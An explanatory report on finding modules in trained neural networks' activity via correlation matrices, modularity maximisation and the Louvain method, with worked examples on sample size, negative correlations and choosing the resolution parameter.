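# Detecting modules in neural network activity with modularity maximisation and partition comparison

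## What does it mean for a trained network's activity to have modules?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. A unit is whichever of these elements a researcher chooses to group, usually an artificial neuron but sometimes a larger part such as an attention head (a component of a language model that carries information from one word to another). Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit's output raises or lowers another's, and they stay fixed afterwards. A unit's activation, or activity, is the number it outputs for a given input at a given moment, so it varies even after training. A trained network's activity has modules when its units fall into groups whose activations rise and fall together more closely than a stated baseline predicts.

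In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 100 recurrent units, which feed back into one another and so carry information from one moment to the next. In the task, taken from neuroscience, a network receives two noisy streams of numbers, drawn from bell curves with different averages, while a "fixation" input stays on. When the fixation input goes off, the network has to indicate which stream had the larger average, and the more active of two output units counts as its answer. Recording the activity of all 100 recurrent units at every time step produces a table with one row per unit.

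The correlation between any two rows is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the two units rise and fall in perfect step, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if neither pattern holds. A hundred units make 4,950 pairs, and the table of all their correlations is the activity correlation matrix. The whole procedure depends on treating this matrix as a weighted network, which is a set of points joined by links of different strengths. Each point is a unit, and the strength of the link between two units is their correlation, whether or not any signal passes between them.

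A partition assigns every unit to exactly one group. A module, which network scientists also call a "community", is a group whose members have stronger links to each other than the baseline predicts. Tanner and colleagues found four modules in the example network. The average activity of one module rose as evidence accumulated for stream 1 (a correlation of 0.78 with the running difference between the streams), while that of another fell (−0.86). The remaining two were active at the start and at the end of the fixation period.

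### Activity, wiring and jobs

Those four are functional modules, which come from correlations of activity. Structural modules come from the connection weights, so finding them doesn't require running the network. The two kinds can differ, because two units with no connection between them will have nearly identical activity if the same input drives both. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) point out in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that weights in a simple layered network join only neighbouring layers, whereas a correlation can join any two units.

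*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for attention heads. Its structural measure is how well the directions in which one head writes line up with the directions a later head reads, which can be computed from the weights alone. Its functional measure is the correlation between the sizes of the heads' outputs over a large sample of text. Heads in the same layer all read from one shared channel, and the paper warns that this alone can greatly inflate the correlations between them. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (Betzel, 2020) reviews evidence for both kinds of module in brains and finds that there, too, they correspond only inexactly. Anatomical modules tend to be contiguous patches of tissue, while functional ones often have parts scattered across the brain.

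A module of either kind need not do a distinct job. Saying that it does is a stronger claim, and the field's vocabulary makes it easy to imply this by accident. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman use "functional modularity" to mean that the parts of a network perform specialised and distinct functions. Many brain-imaging papers mean only that some signals correlate. This report uses "functional module" in the weaker sense, so a functional module may not have a distinct function.

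Béna and Goodman borrow the example of a car's speedometer. Pictures of it reveal the car's speed but very little about what moves the car. The needle's position correlates closely with speed, but breaking the needle would not slow the car. Similarly, a group of units can track the evidence in a decision task without any later part of the network using it.

Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely connected halves with few links between them, and gave them pairs of handwritten digits. The halves could divide the task by each recognising one digit and passing a single bit (odd or even) to the other. They reliably specialised in this way only when the separation of the wiring was extreme.

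The right kind of damage would establish that part of a network has a distinct job. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe neuroscience's standard, the double dissociation. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Half of that pattern is much weaker evidence, because the impaired ability may just be the more fragile of the two. Saha and colleagues note that researchers usually settle for a proxy, whether units respond more to one task than to another. Béna and Goodman caution that even double dissociations can mislead when they rest on single lesions.

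In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open large language model from Meta, by their repeated influence on the same predictions rather than by correlated activity. They then tested whether each group was both necessary and sufficient for its behaviour. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, favours words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Deleting the six shifted the probability of the model's top prediction by an average of 0.42, when that probability had averaged only 0.57 before the deletion. When they instead kept the six, plus four others that matter on a large share of all text, and deleted the rest of the neurons in those layers (about 86,000), the shift was only 0.08. This is good evidence that the group does a job within the layers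 tested, and correlations in activity alone could not provide it.

### From karate clubs to brains to trained networks

The procedure began in network science, with data on friendships and collaborations. In *Community structure in social and biological networks*, Girvan and Newman (2001) pointed out that many real networks contain tightly knit groups with only looser connections between them, and proposed a way to find these groups. In *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, Newman and Girvan (2004) observed that their algorithms always return some division, even of a completely random network with no groups. To measure how good a division is, they introduced modularity, written Q, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. A Q of 0 means a division is no better than random, and the networks with real groups that they examined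 mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Newman and Girvan's best-known test case is a karate club of 34 people. A researcher was mapping friendships in the club when a dispute over fees split it in two. Given only the friendships from before the split, one version of the algorithm assigned all but one member to the side they later joined, with Q around 0.4. Newman and Girvan also reduced a network of 145 physicists, linked by joint papers, to 13 groups with lines between them. They called this coarse-graining and expected it to be invaluable for networks too large to understand by eye.

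Brain imaging fits that description. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking changes in blood flow in thousands of small blocks of tissue at once. In 2007, Schwarz, Gozzi and Bifone applied modularity to scans of rats given the antidepressant fluoxetine (*Community structure and modularity in networks of correlated brain activity*). Their units were 11,492 image pixels. They linked two pixels when the strength of their responses to the drug varied together across rats, and kept only the strongest 2% of links. (Most later work correlates activity over time instead.) The best partition they found had three communities, with Q = 0.38.

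Two of the three communities made anatomical sense. One covered mainly deep structures such as the striatum and thalamus, and the parts of the cortex densely connected to them. Another held most of the remaining cortex. Both were symmetrical between left and right, although the method did not impose symmetry. The last community, with 3,324 pixels, or almost three in ten, lay mostly around the edge of the brain and in the fluid-filled ventricles, the white matter and the cerebellum. Schwarz and colleagues recognised that the algorithm must assign every connected pixel to a community, so a community may be no more than the leftovers. When they compared links inside and outside each group, the leftover community was visibly looser than the other two.

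None of this was apparent from the value of 0.38, because Q scores a whole partition, and a partition with a respectable score can include a group that means very little. Newman and Girvan had found the same value for a two-way split of 62 bottlenose dolphins, which seemed to match a real, temporary separation of the animals.

Researchers soon applied the approach to people. In 2009, *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans* reported significant modules in spontaneous fMRI activity and associated them with many well-known brain functions. Betzel later wrote in a review that "wherever neuroscientists search for communities, communities tend to appear". He takes this as a sign that nervous systems are modular, and the modules' agreement with independently known brain systems supports him. But Newman and Girvan warned that some algorithms always return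 a division, which could also explain why communities appear so often.

The search for modules in artificial networks started with their weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked only at weights and found that large image-recognition networks divide into groups more cleanly than almost all copies of themselves with shuffled weights. In 2024, Tanner and colleagues noted that few studies had looked for modules in the activity of such networks, and they did so using the brain-imaging method almost unchanged. Soligo and colleagues applied that method to small networks that learn by trial and error to navigate a grid, and Li and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of language models. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for modules with their own algorithm, which groups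 neurons and texts at the same time so that each group of neurons is strongly active on its own group of texts. They assign each neuron to a single module and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### Why interpretability researchers want modules

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, and its basic difficulty is the number of parts. Six of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B contain about 86,000 neurons. Soligo and colleagues say that going through neurons one by one fails because there are too many and a single neuron is rarely meaningful in isolation. Filan and colleagues describe the hoped-for alternative, in which an analyst inspects each module separately and then combines the findings into an account of the whole network.

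Tanner and colleagues connect this hope to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that people can understand complex systems largely because many of them are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts affect one another weakly enough to be described more or less separately. When Tanner and colleagues replaced each unit's activity in the decision network with the mean activity of its module, the result still correlated with the original recording at 0.71 on average. This loses a good deal of detail, but it replaces a hundred curves with a handful, which is few enough for a person to follow.

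Principal component analysis, the usual way to summarise a large recording in a few curves, also produces averages of this kind, and in the decision network it gives similar curves. But every unit has some share in every component, so removing one component affects all the units. A module is a definite set of units, so a researcher can switch it off and see what breaks. Working with groups can also reveal things that tests on single units miss. In the six-neuron group that handles "an", Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one neuron did almost no damage, while removing several together disrupted the prediction.

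Safety is another motive for finding modules. Soligo and colleagues want to use them as units for auditing a system and for intervening directly on undesirable behaviour. Li and colleagues add that most existing tools start from a known behaviour and trace it to the parts responsible, which doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which behaviours to investigate. A map of modules can be made without starting from a known behaviour. Li and colleagues present theirs as a source of hypotheses for later causal tests, which seems the right amount to claim.

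All of these benefits depend on the modules doing reasonably separate jobs, and the correlations can't guarantee that. Separate jobs may not even need separate units: Saha and colleagues report networks in which two tasks come apart under the right kind of damage although the same units take part in both. So a complete study has to go beyond finding groups. It runs roughly like this:

1. Record the activity of every unit over the same inputs or time steps.
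2. Correlate every pair of units, and treat the resulting matrix as a weighted network.
3. Partition the units, usually with the Louvain method, a fast search for a partition with high Q.
4. Compare the partition with others, for instance one from the weights, using the adjusted Rand index, a similarity score for partitions.
5. Test the result against a null distribution, the values that the same statistic takes once shuffling has removed the structure of interest.
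6. Intervene by disabling one module at a time, and measure what the network can no longer do.

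## How is recorded activity turned into a network of units?

The first two steps, recording activity and correlating it, involve a series of decisions that can each change which modules appear. Betzel warns newcomers to brain networks to expect this even with the simplest algorithms. Most of these decisions have no single right answer, but a few have options that are clearly wrong.

### Units, signals and inputs

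The choice of units limits what a module can contain. Li and colleagues grouped the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. They left out the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers, so their modules cannot include those neurons. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, kept only the neurons with the highest average activity for each class of image. Their communities therefore exclude the rest of the network.

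Calculating a correlation requires one number per unit per sample, but even a single neuron can have two signals to choose from. The recurrent units in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) have both an internal state and a firing rate, which is the state squashed into the range from −1 to 1. The two signals give different correlations because a large change in the state can produce only a small change in the firing rate. For example, states of 1 and 5 become firing rates of 0.76 and 1.00.

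Attention heads need a more drastic reduction because each head in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Li and colleagues replace these numbers with their norm, which is the length of the arrow they define in space. The norm measures the size of a head's output but not its direction, so two heads that always produce exactly opposite outputs have identical norms and correlate at 1.

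Correlations also depend on the inputs. Tanner and colleagues trained one network on two tasks and found that they could tell from the partition alone which task it was performing. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues warn that functional modularity can be "ephemerally dependent on the input". When Li and colleagues compare two language models, they run both over the same 100,000 tokens, which makes the comparison fair, but the modules are still specific to that text.

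Inputs can impose structure even on an untrained network. Tanner and colleagues fed random input through the same input weights into many networks, each with different random recurrent weights. The resulting correlation matrices resembled one another, with an average similarity of 0.47. Some of the pattern in a trained network's matrix may therefore come from the way input enters the network. Running an untrained copy on the same inputs would test this and takes little compute.

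Researchers must then choose which samples to pool. Pooling can create correlations that are absent from each set of samples on its own. Suppose two units both average 1 during one task and 0 during another, and within each task they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is 0 within either task, but 0.5 when equal numbers of samples from the two tasks are pooled. This correlation helps to identify units that prefer the same task, but it is misleading if the aim is to find units that fluctuate together. Subtracting each unit's average for each task before pooling removes it.

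### Pearson's formula and its error

For units x and y, each with T samples, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages and each sum runs over all T samples. The top of the fraction grows when both units are above average together or below average together. The bottom rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Since the formula removes each unit's average and scale, a unit whose activity barely moves counts for as much as one that swings widely.

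The formula also gives unrelated units an expected value of about 0, unlike some measures of joint activity. Mostafa and Mondal, for example, set the weight of the link between two neurons to the share of a class's images on which both exceed their own averages for that class. If two unrelated neurons each exceed their average on half the images, both will do so on about a quarter of them, so their link will have a weight of about 0.25.

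The expected correlation between two unrelated units is 0, but with T independent samples the measured correlation typically differs from 0 by about 1/√T. At T = 100 this is 0.1, and about one unrelated pair in twenty will land beyond ±0.2. A hundred unrelated units form 4,950 pairs, so roughly 250 would land beyond ±0.2 by chance. A search for the best grouping will use these chance correlations along with real ones.

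Tanner and colleagues' recording of the decision task has 2,200 time points, which would bring the error down to 0.02 if the points were independent. They aren't. A unit that is active at one step is usually still active at the next, so the next step adds little new information. If each unit's activity depends directly only on its own previous value, and the two units are unrelated, the effective number of samples is

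T_eff = T × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the correlations of each unit with itself one step earlier. With a and b both at 0.9, the 2,200 points are worth about 231, and the error triples to 0.07. A value of 0.9 is realistic for some networks: in Tomoda and colleagues' memory task, each unit keeps nine-tenths of its previous state at every step.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that dependence between successive samples can make chance correlations look significant. They correlated the activity of one brain region with that of 114 regions in a different person's brain, where any relationship had to be a coincidence. About six regions should have passed the usual 5% significance test, but 40 did. After a correction for the dependence, three passed. The size of the correction varied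 greatly between pairs because activity changes more slowly in some regions than in others. In an artificial network, slow units would likewise have larger accidental correlations than fast ones, and could look like a module for that reason alone.

Tokens have a similar problem, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and an author. The effective number of samples is probably between the number of separate texts and the number of tokens. For 100,000 tokens from 100 texts, that would put the error between 0.003 and 0.1.

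A trained network is a fixed program, so its correlations over a given set of inputs are exact if nothing random is added while it runs. They are still imperfect estimates of the correlations that new inputs would give, which are usually what readers want to know. Artificial networks have a large advantage over brains here because researchers can easily run more trials or texts to reduce this error.

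### What to do with negative correlations

Many network methods accept only positive links, so researchers have to decide how to treat negative correlations. In an example with four units and four time steps, A has the activity 1, 2, 3, 4 and B has 1, 3, 2, 4, so both rise overall. C has 4, 3, 2, 1 and D has 4, 2, 3, 1, so both fall overall.

| Pair | Signed correlation | Absolute value | Negatives set to zero |
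|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and C | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and D | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The signed correlations separate the rising pair from the falling pair, and so do the correlations with negatives set to zero. With absolute values, every unit has a strong link to every other, the strongest links join a rising unit to a falling one, and the partition with the highest Q puts all four units in one group.

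The two evidence-tracking modules in Tanner and colleagues' decision network oppose each other in this way. Taking the absolute values of the links would probably have merged the modules. Tanner and colleagues instead kept the signs and used a form of modularity that handles positive and negative links separately.

Absolute values suit some questions. Tomoda and colleagues used them on networks trained to remember two independent on/off bits. A unit that rises when a bit is on and a unit that falls when it is on carry the same information about that bit, so there is a case for grouping them. Using absolute values groups units that carry related information even if their activity changes in opposite directions, whereas using signed correlations groups units that are active together.

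Taking absolute values also turns noise into links. Chance correlations are as often negative as positive, so they average to zero if their signs are kept. Their absolute values average about 0.8/√T for T independent samples, so with 100 samples every unrelated pair gets a link of about 0.08. Setting negative correlations to zero instead halves this bias.

Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero, partly because the standard Louvain method needs non-negative links. This makes negatively correlated units indistinguishable from uncorrelated ones. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Introduction to correlation networks* that this discards useful evidence, because strong negative correlations should fall between groups and can help locate the boundary.

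### Weak links, self-links and silent units

A threshold removes all links weaker than a cut-off, and many studies then give every remaining link a weight of 1. Schwarz and colleagues did both with their rat scans to make the computation manageable, and acknowledged that they lost the full range of correlation strengths. This is rarely necessary for a network of a hundred or a thousand units.

Masuda and colleagues advise against using a cut-off in strength to classify links as present or absent. Researchers have no agreed way to choose the cut-off, and results often change with it. Comparing networks is especially difficult because, with the same cut-off, a network with generally stronger correlations keeps more links, and many network measures depend heavily on the number of links. Keeping the same share of links in both networks avoids this problem, but it forces weak and possibly accidental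 links into the one with weaker correlations. Keeping all the links at their measured strengths avoids both problems, but it retains thousands of links that are mostly noise. If a study uses a cut-off, it should repeat the analysis over a range of them.

The diagonal of the matrix holds each unit's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Leaving it in is a mistake here because it can give a high Q to a network with no structure. For example, if 100 units have no correlation with each other and each is put in its own group, the only links are the self-links. All the link weight then falls inside groups, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so Q is 0.99. Li and colleagues and Tomoda and colleagues remove the diagonal.

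Pearson's formula fails for a unit whose activity never changes, because it would require dividing by zero. This is common in networks whose neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative, since some neurons may stay at zero for an entire dataset. Researchers can drop such units or keep them with no links, but unlinked units usually become groups of one and inflate the number of modules. Nearly silent units are more misleading because the formula still gives a value. If two units are active on the same single input out of 10,000 and silent on the rest, their correlation is exactly 1, based on that one input.

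### Shared input and partial correlation

If each unit's activity is the sum of a signal common to all units and its own independent variation of the same size, every pair correlates at 0.5, even though no unit affects any other. Attention heads share a channel, which puts heads in the same layer in a similar position. Li and colleagues found strong correlations within layers in both GPT-2 Small and a similar model trained differently.

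Two units can also be correlated because each is correlated with a third. Betzel notes that the correlations of A with B and of B with C limit the correlation of A with C. If A–B and B–C are both 0.9, A–C must be at least 0.62. Correlation networks therefore contain many triangles whatever the units are doing, and Masuda and colleagues report heavy clustering even in thresholded networks made from independent random data.

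Partial correlation is the usual remedy. To remove the influence of a signal z, a researcher predicts x from z with a straight-line fit, does the same for y, and correlates what is left over. This is equivalent to

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[ (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) ]

Masuda and colleagues give an example in which x and y don't interact directly. Their correlations with z are 0.7 and 0.6, and their correlation with each other is 0.4. The partial correlation between x and y, which controls for z, is −0.04, close to the correct value of zero.

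The signal z can be one specific nuisance. For example, Li and colleagues remove a measure of the overall size of the numbers in the shared channel, much as some brain-imaging researchers remove the average signal of the whole brain. The signal z can also be all the other units at once, so that each link reflects only what its two units share with no other unit.

Controlling for all the other units requires at least as many samples as units, and the estimates remain noisy until there are many more samples. With 100 units and 120 independent samples, the typical error in estimating a true correlation of zero rises from 0.09 to about 0.23. The method also has a more basic drawback for finding modules, because it removes much of the correlation that makes units a group. If ten units all correlate with one another at 0.5, the correlation between any two is only 0.1 after controlling for the other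 eight, which account for most of what the two share. The method makes more sense for inferring direct connections, and Masuda and colleagues cite brain studies in which partial correlations matched the anatomy better than plain ones did.

Removing one specific signal is safer, but whether to do it depends on the signal. In the decision network, the units of a module vary together because they share a stream of evidence, so subtracting that stream would remove the structure the analysis found. A signal that reaches every unit equally is a better candidate for removal, because it reveals little about which units belong together. Showing the modules with and without the correction lets readers judge how much the result depends on it.

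| Choice | Effect on the result | What a paper should report |
|---|---|---|
| Units and signal | Limits what a module can contain; a norm ignores direction | Units included and left out, and the number that represents each |
| Inputs and pooling | Differences between tasks or texts can create correlations | The inputs, any averages subtracted, and results on other inputs |
| Number of samples | Unrelated units correlate by about 1/√T_eff | T, the number of units, and an estimate of T_eff |
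| Negative correlations | Absolute values merge opposed units; zeros make them look unrelated | The treatment and the share of pairs with negative correlations |
| Threshold | Removes weak links, real or not | The cut-off, the share of links kept, and results over a range |
| Diagonal and silent units | Self-links inflate Q; constant units have no correlation | Removal of the diagonal and the number of units dropped |
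| Shared input | Raises correlations throughout the network or layer | Any signal removed, and results with and without it |

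## How do modularity and the Louvain method pick a partition?

Once the correlation matrix is ready, the third step is to choose a partition, which is one way of dividing the units into groups. Six units have 203 possible partitions, and for a hundred units the number of partitions has 116 digits. Researchers therefore score partitions, usually by modularity, and search for a high-scoring one without trying them all, usually with the Louvain method.

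### The modularity formula

For a network whose links all have weights of zero or more, modularity is

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − γ k_i k_j / 2m)

where the sum runs over every pair of units i and j in the same group. The symbols have these meanings:

- A_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, which here is their correlation.
- k_i is the total weight of unit i's links, or the sum of row i of the matrix.
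- 2m is the sum of all the k's, which counts every link twice, once from each end.
- k_i k_j / 2m is the baseline, the weight expected between i and j by chance.
- γ (gamma) is the resolution parameter, which multiplies the baseline. Ordinary modularity has γ = 1.

The baseline is the average weight the link between two units would have if every link were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random. Unit i would still have links with a total weight of k_i, and a share k_j / 2m of all the halves would belong to unit j, so the link between them would have an average weight of k_i × k_j / 2m. Two units with many strong links therefore need a higher correlation to exceed the baseline than two units with few. Other baselines may suit correlations better, but this one is the default in most software.

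Suppose six units form two blocks, with units 1, 2 and 3 in one and units 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Units correlate at 0.8 within a block and 0.2 between blocks, and the diagonal is zero. Each unit has two links of 0.8 and three of 0.2, so k = 2.2 and 2m = 6 × 2.2 = 13.2. The baseline between any two units is 2.2 × 2.2 / 13.2 = 0.367, which is lower than the correlations within a block and higher than those between blocks.

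If each block is a group, the links inside groups add up to 9.6 (six links of 0.8, each counted twice), which is 0.727 of the total weight. Each group has half of the loose ends, so a randomly rejoined link has a 0.25 chance of falling inside the first group and a 0.25 chance of falling inside the second. The baseline share is therefore 0.5, and with γ = 1, Q = 0.727 − 0.5 = 0.227.

Putting all six units in one group gives a Q of 0, because all the actual weight and all the weight expected under the baseline fall inside that group. Putting each unit in its own group gives −0.167. This score is negative because the sum also pairs each unit with itself, and so subtracts a baseline for a self-link that the matrix doesn't have. Every partition loses the same 0.167 this way, so the ranking is unaffected.

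The Q of 0.227 is below the 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan found in networks with real groups, even though the blocks are very clear. Their networks had no link between most pairs of nodes, but a correlation matrix links nearly every pair, and the many weak links between groups lower Q. Q also depends on the number of groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007) that n completely separate groups of equal weight have a Q of only 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.95 for twenty. A difference in Q between two networks may therefore reflect only a difference in how many groups they have or how dense their links are.

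### The Louvain method

No known algorithm quickly finds the highest possible Q in large networks, so researchers settle for a good approximation. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) proposed the most popular way to find one. Other researchers named it the Louvain method because its authors were based in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium.

The method starts with every unit in a group of its own and then visits the units one at a time. At each visit it takes the unit out of its group and calculates how much Q would rise if the unit joined each group to which it has a link. In the compact form that Soloviev, Coyle and colleagues (2026) give in *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis*, with γ added, the gain from placing unit i in group C is

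ΔQ = (1/m) × (k_i,C − γ k_i K_C / 2m)

where k_i,C is the total weight of the links from i to the members of C, and K_C is the sum of the members' k's. The unit joins the group with the largest gain, or returns to its old group if no other group offers more.

For the six units, m is 6.6. Suppose the method visits them in order, with γ = 1. Joining unit 1 to either unit 2 or unit 3 would raise modularity by (0.8 − 0.367) / 6.6 = 0.066, while joining it to any unit of the other block would lower modularity by 0.025. Units 2 and 3 tie, and here unit 1 joins unit 2. Moving unit 2 out of this pair would not raise modularity. Unit 3 has links of 0.8 to both members of the pair, so joining them raises modularity by 0.131. The other block then forms in the same way.

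| Move | Link weight | Baseline | Change in Q | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, every unit alone | – | – | – | −0.167 |
| 1 joins 2 | 0.8 | 0.367 | +0.066 | −0.101 |
| 3 joins 1 and 2 | 1.6 | 0.733 | +0.131 | 0.030 |
| 4 joins 5 | 0.8 | 0.367 | +0.066 | 0.096 |
| 6 joins 4 and 5 | 1.6 | 0.733 | +0.131 | 0.227 |
| Merge the two blocks (rejected) | 1.8 | 3.3 | −0.227 | 0 |

The method then goes through all the units again, because later moves can make an earlier one look worse. In this example, no unit moves this time. If unit 1 switched blocks, for instance, Q would fall by 0.131 when it left and by another 0.076 when it joined the other three. The first phase ends when a full round produces no moves.

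Moving single units can't merge two finished groups, even if the merger would raise Q, because moving the first unit would usually lower Q. The second phase, aggregation, makes such mergers possible by building a smaller network in which each group becomes one node. The link between two nodes has the total weight of the links between their groups, and each node has a self-link with the weight inside its group. These self-links are necessary, unlike the 1s on the diagonal of the original matrix. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) explain in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* that the self-links ensure that a partition of the small network has the same Q as the corresponding partition of the original.

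The six units shrink to two nodes, each with a self-link of 4.8 (three links of 0.8, counted twice) and a link of 1.8 between them. The first phase now runs again on this network. Its only possible move is to merge the two nodes, which would lose 0.227, so the method stops and returns the two blocks. In general:

```
input: matrix A with a zero diagonal, and a value of gamma
G = the network given by A

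repeat
    put every node of G in a group of its own
    repeat
        for each node i of G, in random order
            take i out of its group
            for its old group and every group C it has a link to
                gain(C) = (1/m) * (weight from i to C
                                   - gamma * k_i * K_C / 2m)
            put i in the group with the largest gain
            (if its old group ties for the largest, put i back there)
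    until a full round moves no node

    if every node of G is still alone, stop
    G = a new network with one node per group
        link between two nodes = total weight between their groups
        self-link of a node    = total weight inside its group,
                                 with every link counted twice

output: for each original unit, the group it ended up in
```

Blondel and colleagues report that on the karate club network Newman and Girvan had tested, the first round of the two phases puts the 34 members into six groups and the second merges those into four, with Q = 0.42. This Q is higher than that of the two-way division that nearly matched the club's real split, even though the four groups match that split less closely. The four groups may well reflect real circles of friends within each side, but we can't tell that from Q alone.

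The Louvain method became popular because it is fast. Blondel and colleagues used it to partition a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. A matrix of a hundred units takes well under a second, so someone studying a small trained network can easily run the method hundreds of times, and has good reasons to do so.

### What the resolution parameter does

Reichardt and Bornholdt introduced γ in *Statistical Mechanics of Community Detection*. Placing two units in the same group raises Q if their correlation exceeds γ times their baseline, and lowers it otherwise. In the six-unit example, every pair has a baseline of 0.367, so the cut-off is a correlation of 0.367γ. The two blocks are the best partition when this cut-off lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so γ must lie between 0.2/0.367 = 0.55 and 0.8/0.367 = 2.18. Below that range, grouping any pair raises Q, so the best partition is a single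 group. Above it, grouping any pair lowers Q, so the best partition puts each unit in its own group.

| γ | Best partition | Its Q(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | One group of six | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | One group of six | 0.50 |
| 1 | Two blocks | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | Two blocks | −0.02 |
| 2 | Two blocks | −0.27 |
| 3 | Six groups of one | −0.50 |

The scores in the last column decrease from top to bottom, as they would in any network with non-negative links. For a fixed partition, Q(γ) is the share of weight inside groups minus γ times the share that the baseline predicts. Weir, Emmons and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Processing Partitions to Identify Domains of Modularity Optimization*, plot this as a straight line against γ. In the example, the line is 1 − γ for the single group, 0.727 − 0.5γ for the two blocks, and −0.167γ for the six lone units. The best attainable Q at any γ is the height of the highest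 line there, which falls as γ rises because every line slopes downward.

For this reason, γ can't be chosen by looking for the highest Q(γ). The smallest γ tested would always score highest, and at γ = 0 a single group containing everything gets a perfect 1. *Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles* (2026), which groups 313 towns, still uses this method, running Louvain at 20 values of γ from 0.1 to 2.0 and adopting the partition with the highest modularity. Scoring every partition with ordinary Q, whatever γ produced it, doesn't help either. Ordinary Q is Q(γ) at γ = 1, so picking the partition with the highest ordinary Q amounts to choosing γ = 1.

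### How to choose it

Betzel stresses that γ = 1 has no special status, and that leaving γ out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1. One alternative he suggests is to run the method many times at each γ and prefer values where the runs return very similar partitions. If there is one clear answer at that scale, runs that visit the units in different orders should all find it. *Community detection in networks: A user guide* (2016) gives the same advice and adds that a good partition should also stay much the same when γ changes slightly.

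This second idea leads to a search for plateaus, which are ranges of γ over which the partition hardly changes. *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) tests this search on artificial networks with known groups. One network has ten large groups of 100 nodes, each made of five smaller groups of 20. When both levels are distinct, each has its own plateau. In that case there is no single right γ because both levels are real, and a study should report both.

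Weir and colleagues make the search for plateaus more exact. They pool the partitions from all runs at all values of γ, draw the line for each, and discard any partition whose line is never the highest. Two lines cross at

γ = (difference in weight share inside groups) / (difference in baseline share)

For the single group and the two blocks, this is (1 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, the lower limit found above. Each surviving partition has an exact range of γ over which it scores higher than all the others, and a wide range counts in its favour. In their examples, between one partition in 20 and one in 1,785 survived. *Gene communities in co-expression networks across different tissues* (2023) applies the rule to correlations between genes, using 15 values of γ from 1 to 4 and choosing from the two widest ranges.

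Choosing γ by stability or by width can select a trivial partition. At γ = 0.25 every run puts all six units in one group, and at γ = 3 every run puts each unit in its own group, so the runs agree perfectly at both values. The partition into single units also has the widest range, since it remains the best one for every γ above 2.18. Researchers have to exclude such trivial partitions before they apply either rule.

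A formula for γ also exists. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, proved that maximising Q(γ) is equivalent to fitting a statistical model in which all groups have similar properties. As *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) writes it, the matching value is

γ = (ω₁ − ω₀) / (log ω₁ − log ω₀)

Here ω₁ is the number of links inside groups divided by the number that the baseline predicts, and ω₀ is the same ratio for links between groups. Since both depend on the partition, the procedure finds a partition, recalculates γ from it, and repeats until neither changes. Treating the six-unit correlations as if they were counts of links gives ω₁ = 1.45, ω₀ = 0.55 and γ = 0.93, well inside the range for two blocks. But correlations are not counts, and the proof covers only links that are either present or absent. According to *Relating modularity maximization and stochastic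 block models in multilayer networks* (2018), an equivalent result for weighted links is probably considerably harder to prove. For a correlation matrix, the formula therefore provides only a reasonable starting point.

Another option is to compare the best Q at each γ with the best Q in shuffled data at the same γ, and choose the γ with the largest gap. This takes far more computing, but it accounts directly for the fact that Q(γ) falls as γ rises for every matrix. Whichever rule a study uses, readers will want to know which conclusions hold at neighbouring values of γ.

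### Small groups can disappear

Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that the highest Q can belong to a partition that hides obvious groups. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the expected weight, K₁K₂/2m, where K₁ and K₂ are the total k's of the two groups. This threshold depends on 2m, the total weight of the whole network, but not on how tightly each group holds together. As the rest of the network grows, the expected weight shrinks, until even a single link between the two groups exceeds it.

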